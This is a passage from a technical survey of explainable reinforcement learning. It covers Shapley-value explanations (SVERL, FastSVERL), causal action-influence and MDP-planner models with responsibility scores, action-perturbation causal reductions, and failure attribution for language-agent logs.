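Beechey and colleagues' framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), treats the features of a state as the players. To explain an action, SVERL sets v(C) to the probability that the agent would take that action if it observed only the features in C. A trained policy requires all its inputs, so the researcher has to assume how it would act with fewer.

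In Beechey and colleagues' main example, a driverless car reads a sign at each junction showing the direction and distance to its destination. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the car turns right. Agent A follows the direction if it can see the direction, and otherwise turns at random. Agent B turns right if it sees either "right" or "10 miles", and otherwise turns at random.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
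|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right, knowing both | 1 | 1 |
| Knowing only the direction | 1 | 1 |
| Knowing only the distance | 0.5 | 1 |
| Knowing neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Credit to direction** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Credit to distance** | **0** | **0.25** |

Two features can be added in two orders. For agent A, adding the direction raises the probability by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, so direction gets a score of 0.5. For agent B, the direction adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.25. Both agents make the same turn when given the complete sign, so the difference in scores comes entirely from the assumption about missing information.

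Researchers could train a new policy for each subset of features, but that policy would be solving a different problem and might not resemble the original. They could also replace the missing values with a placeholder, but the agent has no reason to interpret the placeholder as "unknown". SVERL instead averages the existing policy over the states that match what the agent knows:

v(C) = E[ π(S, a) | S_C = s_C ].

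Here π(S, a) is the probability of action a in state S, and the average is over states that share the current values of the features in C, weighted by how often the agent visits them. Beechey and colleagues prove that, of all policies that use only the features in C, this averaged policy is closest to the original in mean squared error.

The car visits two junctions equally often. The sign at the first reads "right, 10 miles" and the sign at the second reads "left, 2 miles". The direction or the distance alone is enough to identify the junction, so the averaging produces agent B's numbers even if the car's program never reads the distance.

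### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

SVERL defines a separate game for each of three things a user might want to explain:

- **Behaviour:** v(C) is the average action probability defined above.
- **Outcomes:** v(C) is the expected return from state s if the agent acts on only the features in C whenever it is in s, and follows its full policy everywhere else.
- **Predictions:** v(C) is the average of an estimate of the return over the visited states that match s on C. The estimate can come from the agent or from an outside observer.

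Suppose the car loses 1 point per turn and gains 10 on reaching its destination. From the first junction, the left and right routes are equally long, so the return is 8 either way. At the second junction, turning left earns 9, while turning right takes the car off the map and earns −1. Direction and distance receive the same credit as each other in every case:

| Junction | Behaviour (the turn taken) | Outcome | Prediction |
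|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign affects the turn but not the return. At the second, a random turn would earn 4 points on average. Turning correctly earns 5 more, and the two features share the credit for this gain. The prediction scores compare each junction's return with the average of 8.5.

Confusing these games can produce badly wrong explanations. Beechey and colleagues consider noughts and crosses between two perfect players, where every position leads to a draw and has an expected return of zero. In their example, the agent has to block the opponent from completing a line. In the outcome game, the opponent's two marks receive the most credit. In the prediction game, every square receives zero, because no square helps to predict a return that never varies. Anyone who took these zeros as reasons for the agent's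 move would wrongly conclude that the board was irrelevant. Several earlier studies computed Shapley values for an agent's value function, so their scores explain the agent's predictions rather than its moves.

Averaging behaviour scores over the states the agent visits also makes them cancel out, because each score measures a departure from the agent's average behaviour. For example, direction gets +0.25 for turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. A plain average therefore cannot rank features by overall importance.

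### Crediting a feature that the policy never uses

Read causally, a feature's score would mean that the feature affected the action. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, tested this reading on the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where X₂ is a perfect copy of X₁. This function could be the policy of a car that brakes exactly when sensor X₁ reads 1. A second sensor, X₂, always gives the same reading but isn't connected to the brakes. Each reading, 0 or 1, occurs half the time.

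SVERL's method is conditional averaging, which fills in the missing features with values that fit the known ones. Marginal averaging instead draws the missing features from their overall distribution and ignores the known ones. When both sensors read 1, the two methods give these probabilities of braking:

| Known | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
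| X₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both sensors | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit to X₁** | **0.25** | **0.5** |
| **Credit to X₂** | **0.25** | **0** |

Under conditional averaging, knowing that X₂ is 1 reveals that X₁ is 1, so X₂ adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. It therefore gets half the credit, although changing it would never affect the brakes. Marginal averaging correctly gives X₂ zero credit, but it requires evaluating the policy with X₁ at 0 and X₂ at 1, a combination that never occurs. The output is obvious for this simple formula, whereas a neural network has not been trained on such an input and could output anything.

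For the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle, conditional averaging would hide the shortcut. The heights of the paddle and the ball were almost perfectly correlated, so the two would get nearly equal credit whichever one the agent used. Marginal averaging could reveal the shortcut, but only by running the network on screens where the paddle and ball heights don't match.

### The case for each kind of averaging

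Janzing and colleagues defend marginal averaging on causal grounds by distinguishing a feature of the world from the number that represents it in the program's input. Setting that number by hand doesn't change the other inputs, so their values should come from their usual joint distribution. Marginal averaging therefore computes the effect of intervening on the program's inputs, without requiring knowledge of how the features cause one another in the world. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) argues that conditional averaging turns correlations in the data into causal effects that do not exist.

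The main argument for conditional averaging is that marginal averaging evaluates the model on impossible inputs. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) built a dataset with 20 features in which the outliers broke the usual correlations in exactly five of them. A good explanation of why a point was an outlier should give those five features the highest scores. Marginal averaging failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise and for two-thirds when it had the most. Conditional averaging made far fewer errors. Marginal scores can also be manipulated. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers altered a model's marginal scores by changing its behaviour only on unrealistic inputs.

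Another experiment by Frye and colleagues can support either side. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The two networks agreed on 98.5% of the data. The marginal score for sex fell to zero in the retrained network, while the conditional scores remained similar. The researchers see the zero as a failure, because the network's predictions hardly changed and any bias in them remains. But if the retrained network has learned to infer sex from the other inputs, the zero may also correctly describe which inputs the network uses.

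Conditional scores are limited too, because they cannot distinguish a policy that reads X₁ from one that reads its copy X₂. The two policies agree on all realistic data, and conditional scores are identical for any two models that do. Frye and colleagues count this property as an advantage, but it is a drawback when the goal is to find which feature a policy reads.

Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional averaging because a policy's response to an invalid state is hard to interpret. They add that most neural networks use every input to some extent, so few features have no effect. This second point is weaker because a user often wants to know which of two correlated features has the larger effect, as in Pong.

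Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and ran an experiment for each side:

- **Loans.** A model predicted whether applicants would default. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top ones to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with marginal scores than with conditional ones. The model was linear, which makes this an easy test, because a marginal score in a linear model equals the change from setting that feature to its average.
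- **Genes.** The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40, because they also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly recommends marginal scores for debugging and finding mechanisms, and conditional scores for measuring how informative a feature is. By that standard, someone who wants to know which input to change in order to change an agent's action should use marginal scores and check that the altered inputs are not too unusual.

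Two other proposals try to avoid the choice. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) intervenes on features but evaluates the model only on realistic inputs or ones close to them. This can help when features are loosely correlated, but not when one feature is a perfect copy of another, because no realistic input separates them. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a causal model of the features and also credits a feature for its indirect effects through others. In Pong, the ball would get credit for its effect on the paddle that the agent watches. The method requires the researcher to know the causal structure, which is often part of what they are trying to find out.

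### Computing the scores

An exact calculation averages over the states for every subset of features, so the number of terms in one explanation grows as 2ⁿ times the number of states, where n is the number of features. A small version of Minesweeper with 16 features and about 175,000 states requires more than 11 billion terms. *BXRL* (2026), which reviews methods for explaining patterns of behaviour, puts the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features.

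Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a faster method called FastSVERL in November 2025. It trains networks to estimate the scores for all states at once:

1. A characteristic model receives a state with some features masked and learns to predict the action probability that the policy gives for the full state. Different states look identical once masked, so the best it can do is output their average, which is the conditional value v(C).
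2. A Shapley model receives a state and an action and outputs a score for each feature. Training picks subsets at random and adjusts the scores so that those in C add up to v(C) − v(∅). With the right weighting of subsets, the exact solution is the set of Shapley values.
3. A final correction spreads any remaining difference equally over the features, so that the scores satisfy the efficiency axiom.

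Computing outcome scores requires another model, because changing the agent's behaviour in one state can affect its rewards many steps later. This model learns to estimate the return for each combination of a state being explained and a subset of features.

Beechey and Şimşek tested the method mainly on Mastermind, a game in which the player works out a hidden code from clues.

| Version | Features | States | What they could check against exact values |
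|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind-222 | 8 | 53 | All three kinds of score |
| Mastermind-333 | 15 | Over 100,000 | Behaviour and predictions |
| Mastermind-463 | 36 | At least 280 billion | None |

In the smallest version, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour and outcome models and for the outcome scores. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1, which is large for a score of 0.25, so this threshold alone does not guarantee precise explanations. Errors also accumulated. Shapley models trained on an approximate characteristic model were less accurate than those trained on exact values.

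The computation required grew much more slowly than 2ⁿ. In a grid world of adjustable size, the amount of training needed increased with the number of states but barely changed with the number of features. In versions of Mastermind with 24 to 36 features, the behaviour models settled after roughly 0.7 to 1.3 million updates each. This shows that training is stable at that scale, but not that the scores are right, because a Shapley model can match its characteristic model perfectly and reproduce all of its errors.

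Beechey and Şimşek also tried a variant that skips the characteristic model. It draws one state that matches the known features and uses the policy's action probability in that state as a noisy estimate of v(C). In Mastermind-222, the variant halved the training time and matched the accuracy of a model trained on exact values. Continuous states remain difficult because the agent's recorded experience covers them only sparsely. There is no proof that the outcome model converges, and Beechey and Şimşek have not tested whether the explanations help people.

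Images add another difficulty because a single pixel is rarely a meaningful feature. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) compresses Atari frames into 16 learned features and scores those using SVERL's conditional definition. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses the same definition. A learned feature may not correspond to an object such as a ghost or a pellet, so a user who sees a high score may still not know what the agent responded to.

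### From a score to an intervention

The scores can show what is hard to see from an agent's play. In Beechey and colleagues' Minesweeper example, the number in one opened square was the only clue that fixed the position of the second mine, and that square received the most credit for both the agent's next move and its expected return. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, one Ms. Pac-Man agent had scores close to zero for every feature because it always took the same action. Comparing the games can also identify features that influence an action but not its result, as at the first junction.

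However, a feature's score does not predict what will happen if someone changes that feature. In the road-sign example, agent B's direction has a score of 0.25, but hiding it changes nothing because the agent can use the distance. Agent A's direction has a score of 0.5, but reversing the arrow changes the probability of turning right by 1. The scores differ from these effects because a Shapley value averages over many combinations of known and unknown features, while an intervention changes one input to a specific value.

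Beechey and colleagues warn that the scores "do not reveal causal mechanisms". In Minesweeper, unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome scores, which suggested that seeing them as unopened made the agent more likely to open them. The researchers then computed each square's contribution to the probability of opening that same square, and the results agreed with this hypothesis. But these contributions were also Shapley values, so the check did not test the hypothesis by intervention.

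*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit. It covers every method whose scores are linear and add up to the difference in output, which includes common Shapley methods. For moderately rich classes of model, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, including whether it relies on a spurious feature. This does not mean that the scores mislead for every agent. Bilodeau and colleagues found that once the question is specific, running the model repeatedly on chosen inputs can work better.

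Outcome scores need particular care because they measure how much knowing a feature helps the agent. *BXRL* points out that a feature can strongly affect how the environment works and still score zero if knowing it would not improve the agent's decisions. Ice on the road might cause many crashes that removing it would prevent, but it would get no credit if the car drove the same way whether or not the road was icy.

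A direct test of the driverless car would be to put up a sign that points right and shows 2 miles. A car that reads only the direction would turn right, and one that reads only the distance would turn left.

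## Causal models of a planned decision

People usually explain someone's action by citing a goal. Saliency maps, counterfactual states and behaviour scores relate an action only to what the agent observes, so they cannot use goals to answer a question such as "Why did it build a supply depot instead of a barracks?" Such an answer needs a model of what each action leads to and which results earn reward. Researchers have built causal models of this kind by modelling either the task the agent performs or the calculation a planning agent uses to choose its actions.

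### Action influence models

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal et al., 2020) introduced the action influence model, a structural causal model (SCM) in which each arrow is labelled with an action. One variable affects another only when the agent takes the action on the arrow between them, so a variable has a separate equation for each action that can change it. Variables with no outgoing arrows represent the rewards.

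Their main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base, train an army and attack the opponent. The agent has four actions, and the graph has nine variables. Building a supply depot increases the number of depots, and building a barracks increases the number of barracks. Both numbers affect how many army units the agent has after training marines. The number of army units affects how many enemy units and buildings an attack destroys, which earns the reward.

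The researchers draw the arrows by hand, and the method learns the equations while the agent trains. It records each step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state, then fits the equations to these records by regression. A step in which the agent built a depot updates only the equation for that action.

To answer a "why" question, the method follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. A long chain could overwhelm the reader, so the answer includes only the variable that the action changes directly, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards.

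A "why not" question requires a comparison. Suppose the agent has 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units. It builds another depot, and the user asks why it did not build a barracks.

1. Trace the chain for the actual action: depots → army units → destroyed units and buildings.
2. Trace the chain for the alternative: barracks → army units → destroyed units and buildings.
3. Use the learned equations to estimate the state in which the alternative would have been the best choice. Here, that state has 3 depots and is otherwise the same.
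4. Keep only what differs, which is 1 depot against 3.

The resulting answer is that the agent built a depot because it needed more depots to achieve its goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. One group saw only videos of the agent playing. Another read which variables each action was likely to increase, a format from earlier research. The other two received causal explanations, one in a short version and the other in a detailed version that broke actions into smaller steps. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

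| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 |
| Causal, short | 10.90 |

People given short causal explanations scored significantly higher than people given no explanation (p = 0.006) or relevant variables (p = 0.034), but people given detailed causal explanations did not. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned little from the videos. Causal explanations had no significant effect on trust in the agent.

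### Adding a model of the agent's choices

Someone who already understands the task has to supply the graph, which may be impractical for a large task. A more basic problem is that the equations describe how actions change the game, so predicting the agent's next action from them requires a further assumption. Madumal and colleagues assumed that the agent would take the action whose equation predicted the largest change in its variable. This assumption worked well in StarCraft II but poorly in some other tasks.

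*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a decision tree that learns to imitate the agent's choices from recorded states and actions. The tree has no more leaves than the agent has actions, which keeps it readable. It predicted the next action more accurately in all six tasks.

| Task | Learned equations (best of three types) | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
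| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Mountain Car | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Bipedal Walker | 56.9% | 68.0% |

A distal action is a later action that the present one makes possible. When 30 people wrote 240 explanations of StarCraft II agents, they often mentioned such actions. Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For instance, a storm leaves water that freezes overnight, and someone slips on the ice. The method trains a recurrent neural network to predict the later action and adds it to the explanation. If the agent trains a marine and the user asks why it did not build a barracks, the answer is that the army has fewer than the optimal 18 units and that training a marine will enable an attack.

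In one study, 90 people each saw three scenarios, with a different type of explanation in each. Compared with no explanation, distal explanations raised the share of correct predictions from 38% to 60% in a battle and from 62% to 80% in a rescue mission. The third scenario was a building task in which participants worked with the agent and chose their own next action. They chose correctly 81% of the time with distal explanations, 50% with action influence models and 46% with no explanation. This was the only scenario in which distal explanations were significantly better than action influence models. Knowing what the agent plans to do later is probably most useful to someone who has to help it.

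The method also uses the hand-drawn graph to shorten the tree's reasons. In one example, the tree chooses to build a depot after checking that there are 4 army units and 1 barracks. The explanation leaves out the barracks because they are not on the causal chain from depots to rewards, even though their number influenced the tree's choice.

### Modelling the planner's calculation

Some agents plan with an explicit MDP, so their rewards and transition probabilities are available to inspect. Nashed and colleagues turn the calculation that produces such an agent's policy into an SCM. Its central equation gives the value of a state s:

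V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, T is the probability of reaching s′ after action a, and R is the reward for doing so. The policy chooses the action with the highest expected value. Every reward, transition probability and value is a variable in the model. To test whether a reward caused an action, a researcher changes that reward, solves the equations again and checks whether the action changes.

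The features of the current state, or state factors, have their own SCM, in which the policy stays fixed.

The researcher decides which variables can count as causes. A house fire needs oxygen, but an investigator normally treats oxygen as a background condition. Similarly, a researcher can treat the rewards as background and look for causes only among the transition probabilities.

If an agent can return to a state it has left, the values of states depend on each other in a circle. For a task with a fixed number of steps, making a separate copy of each state for each step removes the circle, and the analysis is exact. For other tasks, the method looks only a limited number of steps ahead and deletes the arrows that would form circles, so the result is approximate. The analysis of future states is also approximate. Setting a state's value by hand would break the equation that defines it,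 so the method instead searches ahead and keeps the states that contribute most to the current value.

Nashed and colleagues illustrate the framework with a robot on a grid that has four goals, repair points and hazards. At one junction the robot goes left, and each part of the model yields a different explanation of that choice. The scores, explained below, measure how strongly the action depends on each cause.

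| Possible causes | Causes found |
|---|---|
| State factors | The robot's location (0.60); being in an ordinary cell (0.50) |
| Rewards | The reward at goal 3 (0.55); the reward at goal 1 (0.30) |
| Transition probabilities | Where a right turn leads (0.66); where a left turn leads (0.56) |
| Future states | Routes that end at goal 1 |

The state-factor row comes from a version with a different reward for repairs. A simpler variant shows where a score comes from. In it, going left always leads to a reward of 80, while going right leads to 100 with probability p and to 70 otherwise. Ignoring the small cost of each step, going right is worth 70 + 30p. With p at 0.01, the robot goes left. It would go right if p were above 1/3, which is two-thirds of the possible values and close to the reported score of 0.66 for p.

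The reward analysis can also reveal a badly designed objective. When the reward for repairs was 2 instead of −1, the reward at goal 1 was no longer a cause of the left turn, because the robot could earn more reward by repairing itself repeatedly than by finishing its journey.

None of these explanations covers what happens after the choice. They can show why the robot turned left, but not why the turn led to one of its two possible results rather than the other.

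### Causes and responsibility

A simple test for a cause is to change one thing and see whether the action changes. This test fails when two reasons are present and each is sufficient. Suppose a delivery robot stops at a crossing if the light is red or a pedestrian is in the way, and both are true. The robot would still stop if only the pedestrian were removed or only the light were changed to green, so the test identifies neither as a cause.

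Nashed and colleagues therefore use a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that allows other variables to change as well. In slightly simplified form, X = x is an actual cause of an action if it meets three conditions:

1. X has the value x, and the agent takes the action.
2. There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, with new values such that the action stays the same while X = x, even if only some of W changes, but a different value of X together with all the changes to W produces another action.
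3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The pedestrian is a cause of the stop because the light could have been green. With a green light, the robot stops if the pedestrian is there and drives on otherwise. By the same reasoning, the red light is also a cause. The pedestrian and the light together are not an actual cause, because each is a cause alone.

Responsibility measures how close a cause came to being decisive. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018; first published in 2003) defines it as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause. In the crossing example k = 1, so the pedestrian and the light each have a responsibility of 1/2. If the light had been red with nobody on the crossing, the light's responsibility would have been 1. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other votes would have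 to change before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. At 6 votes to 5, each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1.

These numbers depend on how the researcher draws the model. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. If the model includes only the throws and the broken bottle, both children are causes. If it also includes which rock hit the bottle, Suzy's responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0.

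### Mean RESP

Nashed and colleagues compute their scores with an algorithm called Mean RESP, which averages responsibility over many possible changes:

1. Pick a possible cause X and a number β of other variables to vary, starting at 0.
2. Go through every set of β variables and every combination of their values. Skip any combination that changes the action while X keeps its actual value, or that would do so if only part of it applied.
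3. For each remaining combination, try the other values of X and count how often the action changes.
4. Divide the count by the number of combinations, including those skipped, and by 1 + β.

One version stops at the smallest β that gives a positive score, while another continues through the larger sets. An optional step divides by the number of values X can take.

For the pedestrian at the crossing, the score is zero at β = 0. At β = 1, the light can be red or green, and the pedestrian matters only when it is green. The score is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, or 1/8 with the optional step. This is lower than the responsibility of 1/2 because the score also reflects the fraction of possible situations in which the pedestrian matters.

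The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Nashed and colleagues measured running times on Lunar Lander, in which an agent lands a spacecraft, using up to 8 features. Eight features with 20 values each give 25.6 billion possible states, and the exact algorithm quickly became impractical as they added features and values. A sampled version, which draws the sets and values at random, remained fast.

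The sampled version never reports a false cause, because a score can rise only when the algorithm finds a real dependence. It can miss a cause with true score ρ, but the probability is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ after n samples. For a weak cause with a score of 0.05, this bound is about 0.6% after 100 samples. The exact ranking can take longer to get right. In one example with 16 features, the top two causes were correct after 10 samples and the top five after 95.

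Mean RESP is closely related to Shapley values. For a single variable, both average the same kind of difference, but Mean RESP's sampled score gives less weight to cases that require more changes. Nashed and colleagues compared the two methods on 60 states from each of four tasks (Lunar Lander, a taxi, blackjack and highway driving). The sets of most important features differed by about 10% to 20% on average. Changing the definition of a cause within Mean RESP sometimes affected the results more than switching to Shapley values did. There was no known correct answer to check the results against, so the comparison cannot show which method is right.

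Like marginal averaging, Mean RESP may set features to combinations that never occur. Chockler and Halpern mention a stricter definition that considers only allowable combinations, but someone then has to specify which combinations are allowable.

### What people preferred

Nashed and colleagues ran two user studies with clips of a simulated car on a highway. In the first, 189 people watched three clips and ranked seven explanations of each by how well they would help someone understand the car. Four came from the causal framework, one for each type of cause. The others came from older methods based on state factors, rewards or transition probabilities. All seven used the same sentence pattern, "The car … because …". Nashed and Goldman reported this order of preference in 2022:

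1. Causal explanations based on state factors or future states (tied)
2. The older state-factor method
3. Causal explanations based on rewards or transition probabilities (tied)
4. The older reward method
5. The older transition method

For each type of explanation, people preferred the causal version to the older one. But they preferred the older state-factor method to causal explanations based on rewards, so the kind of information mattered as well as the method. The causal explanations could be more detailed. For example, one older explanation was that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal one added that a collision was 2 seconds away in that lane and that the right lane was empty.

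In the second study, 199 people imagined themselves either as a passenger with no control or as a driver who could take over. Each person watched eight clips, each with one causal explanation, and rated how the explanation affected their trust and understanding and whether it was necessary. The two groups differed significantly only in their ratings of explanations based on future states (p = 0.005). The drivers also said whether they would take control after reading each explanation. They were least likely to say they would after a state-factor explanation and most likely after one based on rewards.

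Ratings of trust and understanding had a correlation of 0.68. Everyone in this study received explanations, so it cannot show how much trust people would have had without them. Neither study tested whether people could predict what the car would do. The results therefore concern the plausibility of the explanations, and the case for their faithfulness depends on how the framework models the planner.

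### When a correct model of the task misdescribes the agent

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* points out that the equations in an action influence model show why an action would be a good idea, which may not be why the agent chose it, for example when the agent has learned a shortcut.

The Pong agents that followed their opponent's paddle are an example. In a correct causal graph of Pong, moving the agent's paddle up helps it meet the ball, and returning the ball helps it win points. An explanation based on this graph would be that the agent moved up to reach the ball, even though it was largely tracking the other paddle.

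Testing the explanation on ordinary play would not reveal the mistake. The opponent's paddle followed the ball so closely that a model based on the ball would predict nearly all the same moves. A decision tree trained on recorded games could also fit the data using either object. Even if the tree picked the opponent's paddle, the distal method could remove it from the explanation because the paddle is not on the causal chain from the agent's move to its reward.

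The framework of Nashed and colleagues avoids this gap for an agent that chooses its actions by solving the modelled MDP, because changing a reward and solving again then intervenes on the agent's own decision process. The gap returns if someone applies the same analysis to a neural network trained on the task. Changing a reward in a separate model of Pong does not alter the trained network, so the new solution shows only what an ideal player would do. Nashed and colleagues accept that their explanations based on rewards and transitions do not apply to such networks.

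The state-factor analysis still works because it changes the network's inputs and observes the network's own choice. If the agent relies on the opponent's paddle, moving the paddle while leaving the ball in place should give the paddle a positive score. The earlier experiment that held the paddle still while the ball moved as usual distinguishes between the two explanations in the same way.

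## Perturbing actions to find what caused success or failure

The methods described so far mostly explain an agent's choices, and the results of those choices need a separate explanation. To find which actions made an episode go well or badly, researchers can change the actions and measure the effect on the return. Recordings of ordinary play are not enough, because an action can accompany a bad result without causing it, as when a car brakes hard before a collision.

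### Shifting every action slightly

*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider et al., 2025) adds small random shifts to the actions of a trained policy. At each step, the policy chooses an action Aₜ, such as the torque of a motor, and the environment receives Aₜ + δₜ, where δₜ is the shift. Because the shifts are random, any systematic difference in return between episodes with different shifts is an effect of the shifts.

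A 200-step episode contains hundreds of variables, and a separate effect for each would be hard to read. The researchers' method, nonlinear targeted causal reduction, therefore summarises the episode in a causal model with two variables. The full episode is the low-level SCM, which contains every state, action and reward. The high-level model contains only a target Y, usually the return, and a cause Z that the method has to learn:

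Y = αZ + W,

where α is the strength of the effect and W is noise. Two learned maps connect the levels:

- **τ** computes Z from the states and actions of an episode.
- **ω** converts all the shifts in an episode into a single shift of Z.

The aim is interventional consistency, which means that the simplified model responds to interventions as the full system does. Suppose the researchers lower the torque by 0.2 at step 60, ω converts this into an increase of 0.5 in Z, and α is 4. The high-level model then predicts that the return will rise by 2 on average. If the return in the shifted episodes does rise by 2, the two levels agree about the average. Full consistency requires them to agree about the whole distribution of Y and Z, for every pattern of shifts. (Researchers who build simplified models of a neural network's internal computation use the same requirement, under the name causal abstraction.)

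Training minimises the consistency loss

L = E[ D( P_low(Y, Z; i) ‖ P_high(Y, Z; ω(i)) ) ],

where i is a random pattern of shifts, P_low is the distribution in real episodes with those shifts, P_high is the high-level model's prediction, and D measures the mismatch. In practice, D treats both distributions as bell curves and compares only their means and variances. A flexible τ could satisfy it with a Z that has several separate peaks and is hard to interpret, so a second penalty keeps Z close to a bell curve.

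Kekić and colleagues make τ readable by building it as a sum of scores, one for each variable at each time step. They plot each variable's scores as a heat map, with time on one axis and the variable's value on the other.

### When the learned cause is unique

If many different versions of Z fitted the data equally well, the explanation would be arbitrary. Kekić and colleagues prove that only one version fits under these conditions:

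- Noise and shifts are simply added to the low-level variables.
- The noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the rewards, and its distribution meets a technical condition that the bell curve satisfies.
- Z has some effect on Y.
- The reduction is exactly consistent for every possible shift of every state and action.

Any two reductions that meet these conditions give the same Z except for its scale and zero point, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperature.

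The theorem does not guarantee that an exact reduction exists. The experiments on agents also do not meet the last condition, because they used a finite number of small shifts and shifted only the actions. The researchers conjecture that if the shifts leave some range untested, infinitely many other reductions achieve the same loss. The method found the exact solution in 10 artificial models built to have one. A trained robot has no known solution to compare with, so each finding needs its own check.

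### Biases in a pendulum and a table-tennis robot

In the pendulum task, an agent has to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. Kekić and colleagues shifted the torque during the first 75 of 200 steps and used the reward over the remaining steps as the outcome to explain. For each of two policies, they ran 100 episodes with each of 100,000 patterns of shifts.

The heat maps for the first policy linked higher reward to pendulums that started at the bottom right and swung clockwise, and lower reward to those that started at the bottom left and swung anticlockwise. This was surprising because the task is symmetrical. The researchers compared the average reward for the two starting sides and found a clear gap. The simulator chose the starting position at random, so the comparison was fair even though the researchers had not intervened on it.

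For the second policy, ω indicated that more negative torque would raise the reward. Episodes showed that this was because the policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then drove it round a full turn, instead of holding it upright. This finding comes directly from shifting the torque. The researchers confirmed it by examining the policy's behaviour rather than by correcting the policy.

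An earlier, linear version of the method also found the second policy's fault but missed the first policy's bias, because it shows only whether higher values of a variable are better or worse on average. That does not distinguish between two kinds of swing.

In the other task, a simulated robot arm with air-powered muscles returned table-tennis balls. Episodes went well when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and then forward to meet it, and badly when it swung forward too early. The maps also indicated that the robot had more trouble with balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net. As a check, Kekić and colleagues plotted 400 balls that the robot had missed. More had passed above the racket than below it, and more on the outer side than the inner. This pattern fits the maps, but it comes from observing misses rather than from a new intervention.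 Launching balls along chosen paths would be a more direct test.

Small shifts in an agent's actions show only what happens near the policy's current behaviour. Kekić and colleagues chose shifts just large enough to noticeably reduce performance, because smaller shifts give a weak signal and larger ones change how the agent plays. The results can therefore show that a stroke starts too early, but not that a completely different stroke would work better.

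Z can also combine several causes, such as the timing of the swing and the path of the ball, which the reader then has to separate by studying the heat maps. Because τ adds up a separate score for each variable, it cannot represent a movement that helps only in combination with another. A version with several causes is possible in principle, but it would need extra terms in the loss to keep them distinct.

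### Replacing actions at chosen moments

A game controller's buttons have no values in between, so a researcher has to replace the whole action. StateMask, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2023, searches for steps at which a random action would do just as well. *RICE* (2024), which uses StateMask to help agents whose training has stalled, describes how it works. A second network takes in each state and outputs 0 or 1. At 0 the agent's own action goes ahead, and at 1 a random action replaces it. Training minimises

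|η(π) − η(π̄)|,

where η(π) is the agent's expected return and η(π̄) is its expected return with the replacements. A network that never replaced anything would achieve a perfect score, so training also has to encourage replacement. The important steps are those at which the network keeps the agent's action.

*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) describes a similar search that doesn't interact with the environment. One network predicts the return from a recorded series of states, and another hides as many states as it can without spoiling the prediction. The remaining states help predict the return, but they need not have caused it, as with a frame that displays the final score.

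### Judging a language agent's log

Developers of language agents face the same problem when a task fails after dozens of messages and commands. Several agents often work together, for example one that plans and another that writes code, so developers want to know which agent and which step caused the failure.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems. A decisive error is defined as a step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and the correct answer is the earliest such step. This definition describes an intervention, but the annotators applied it by reading the logs.

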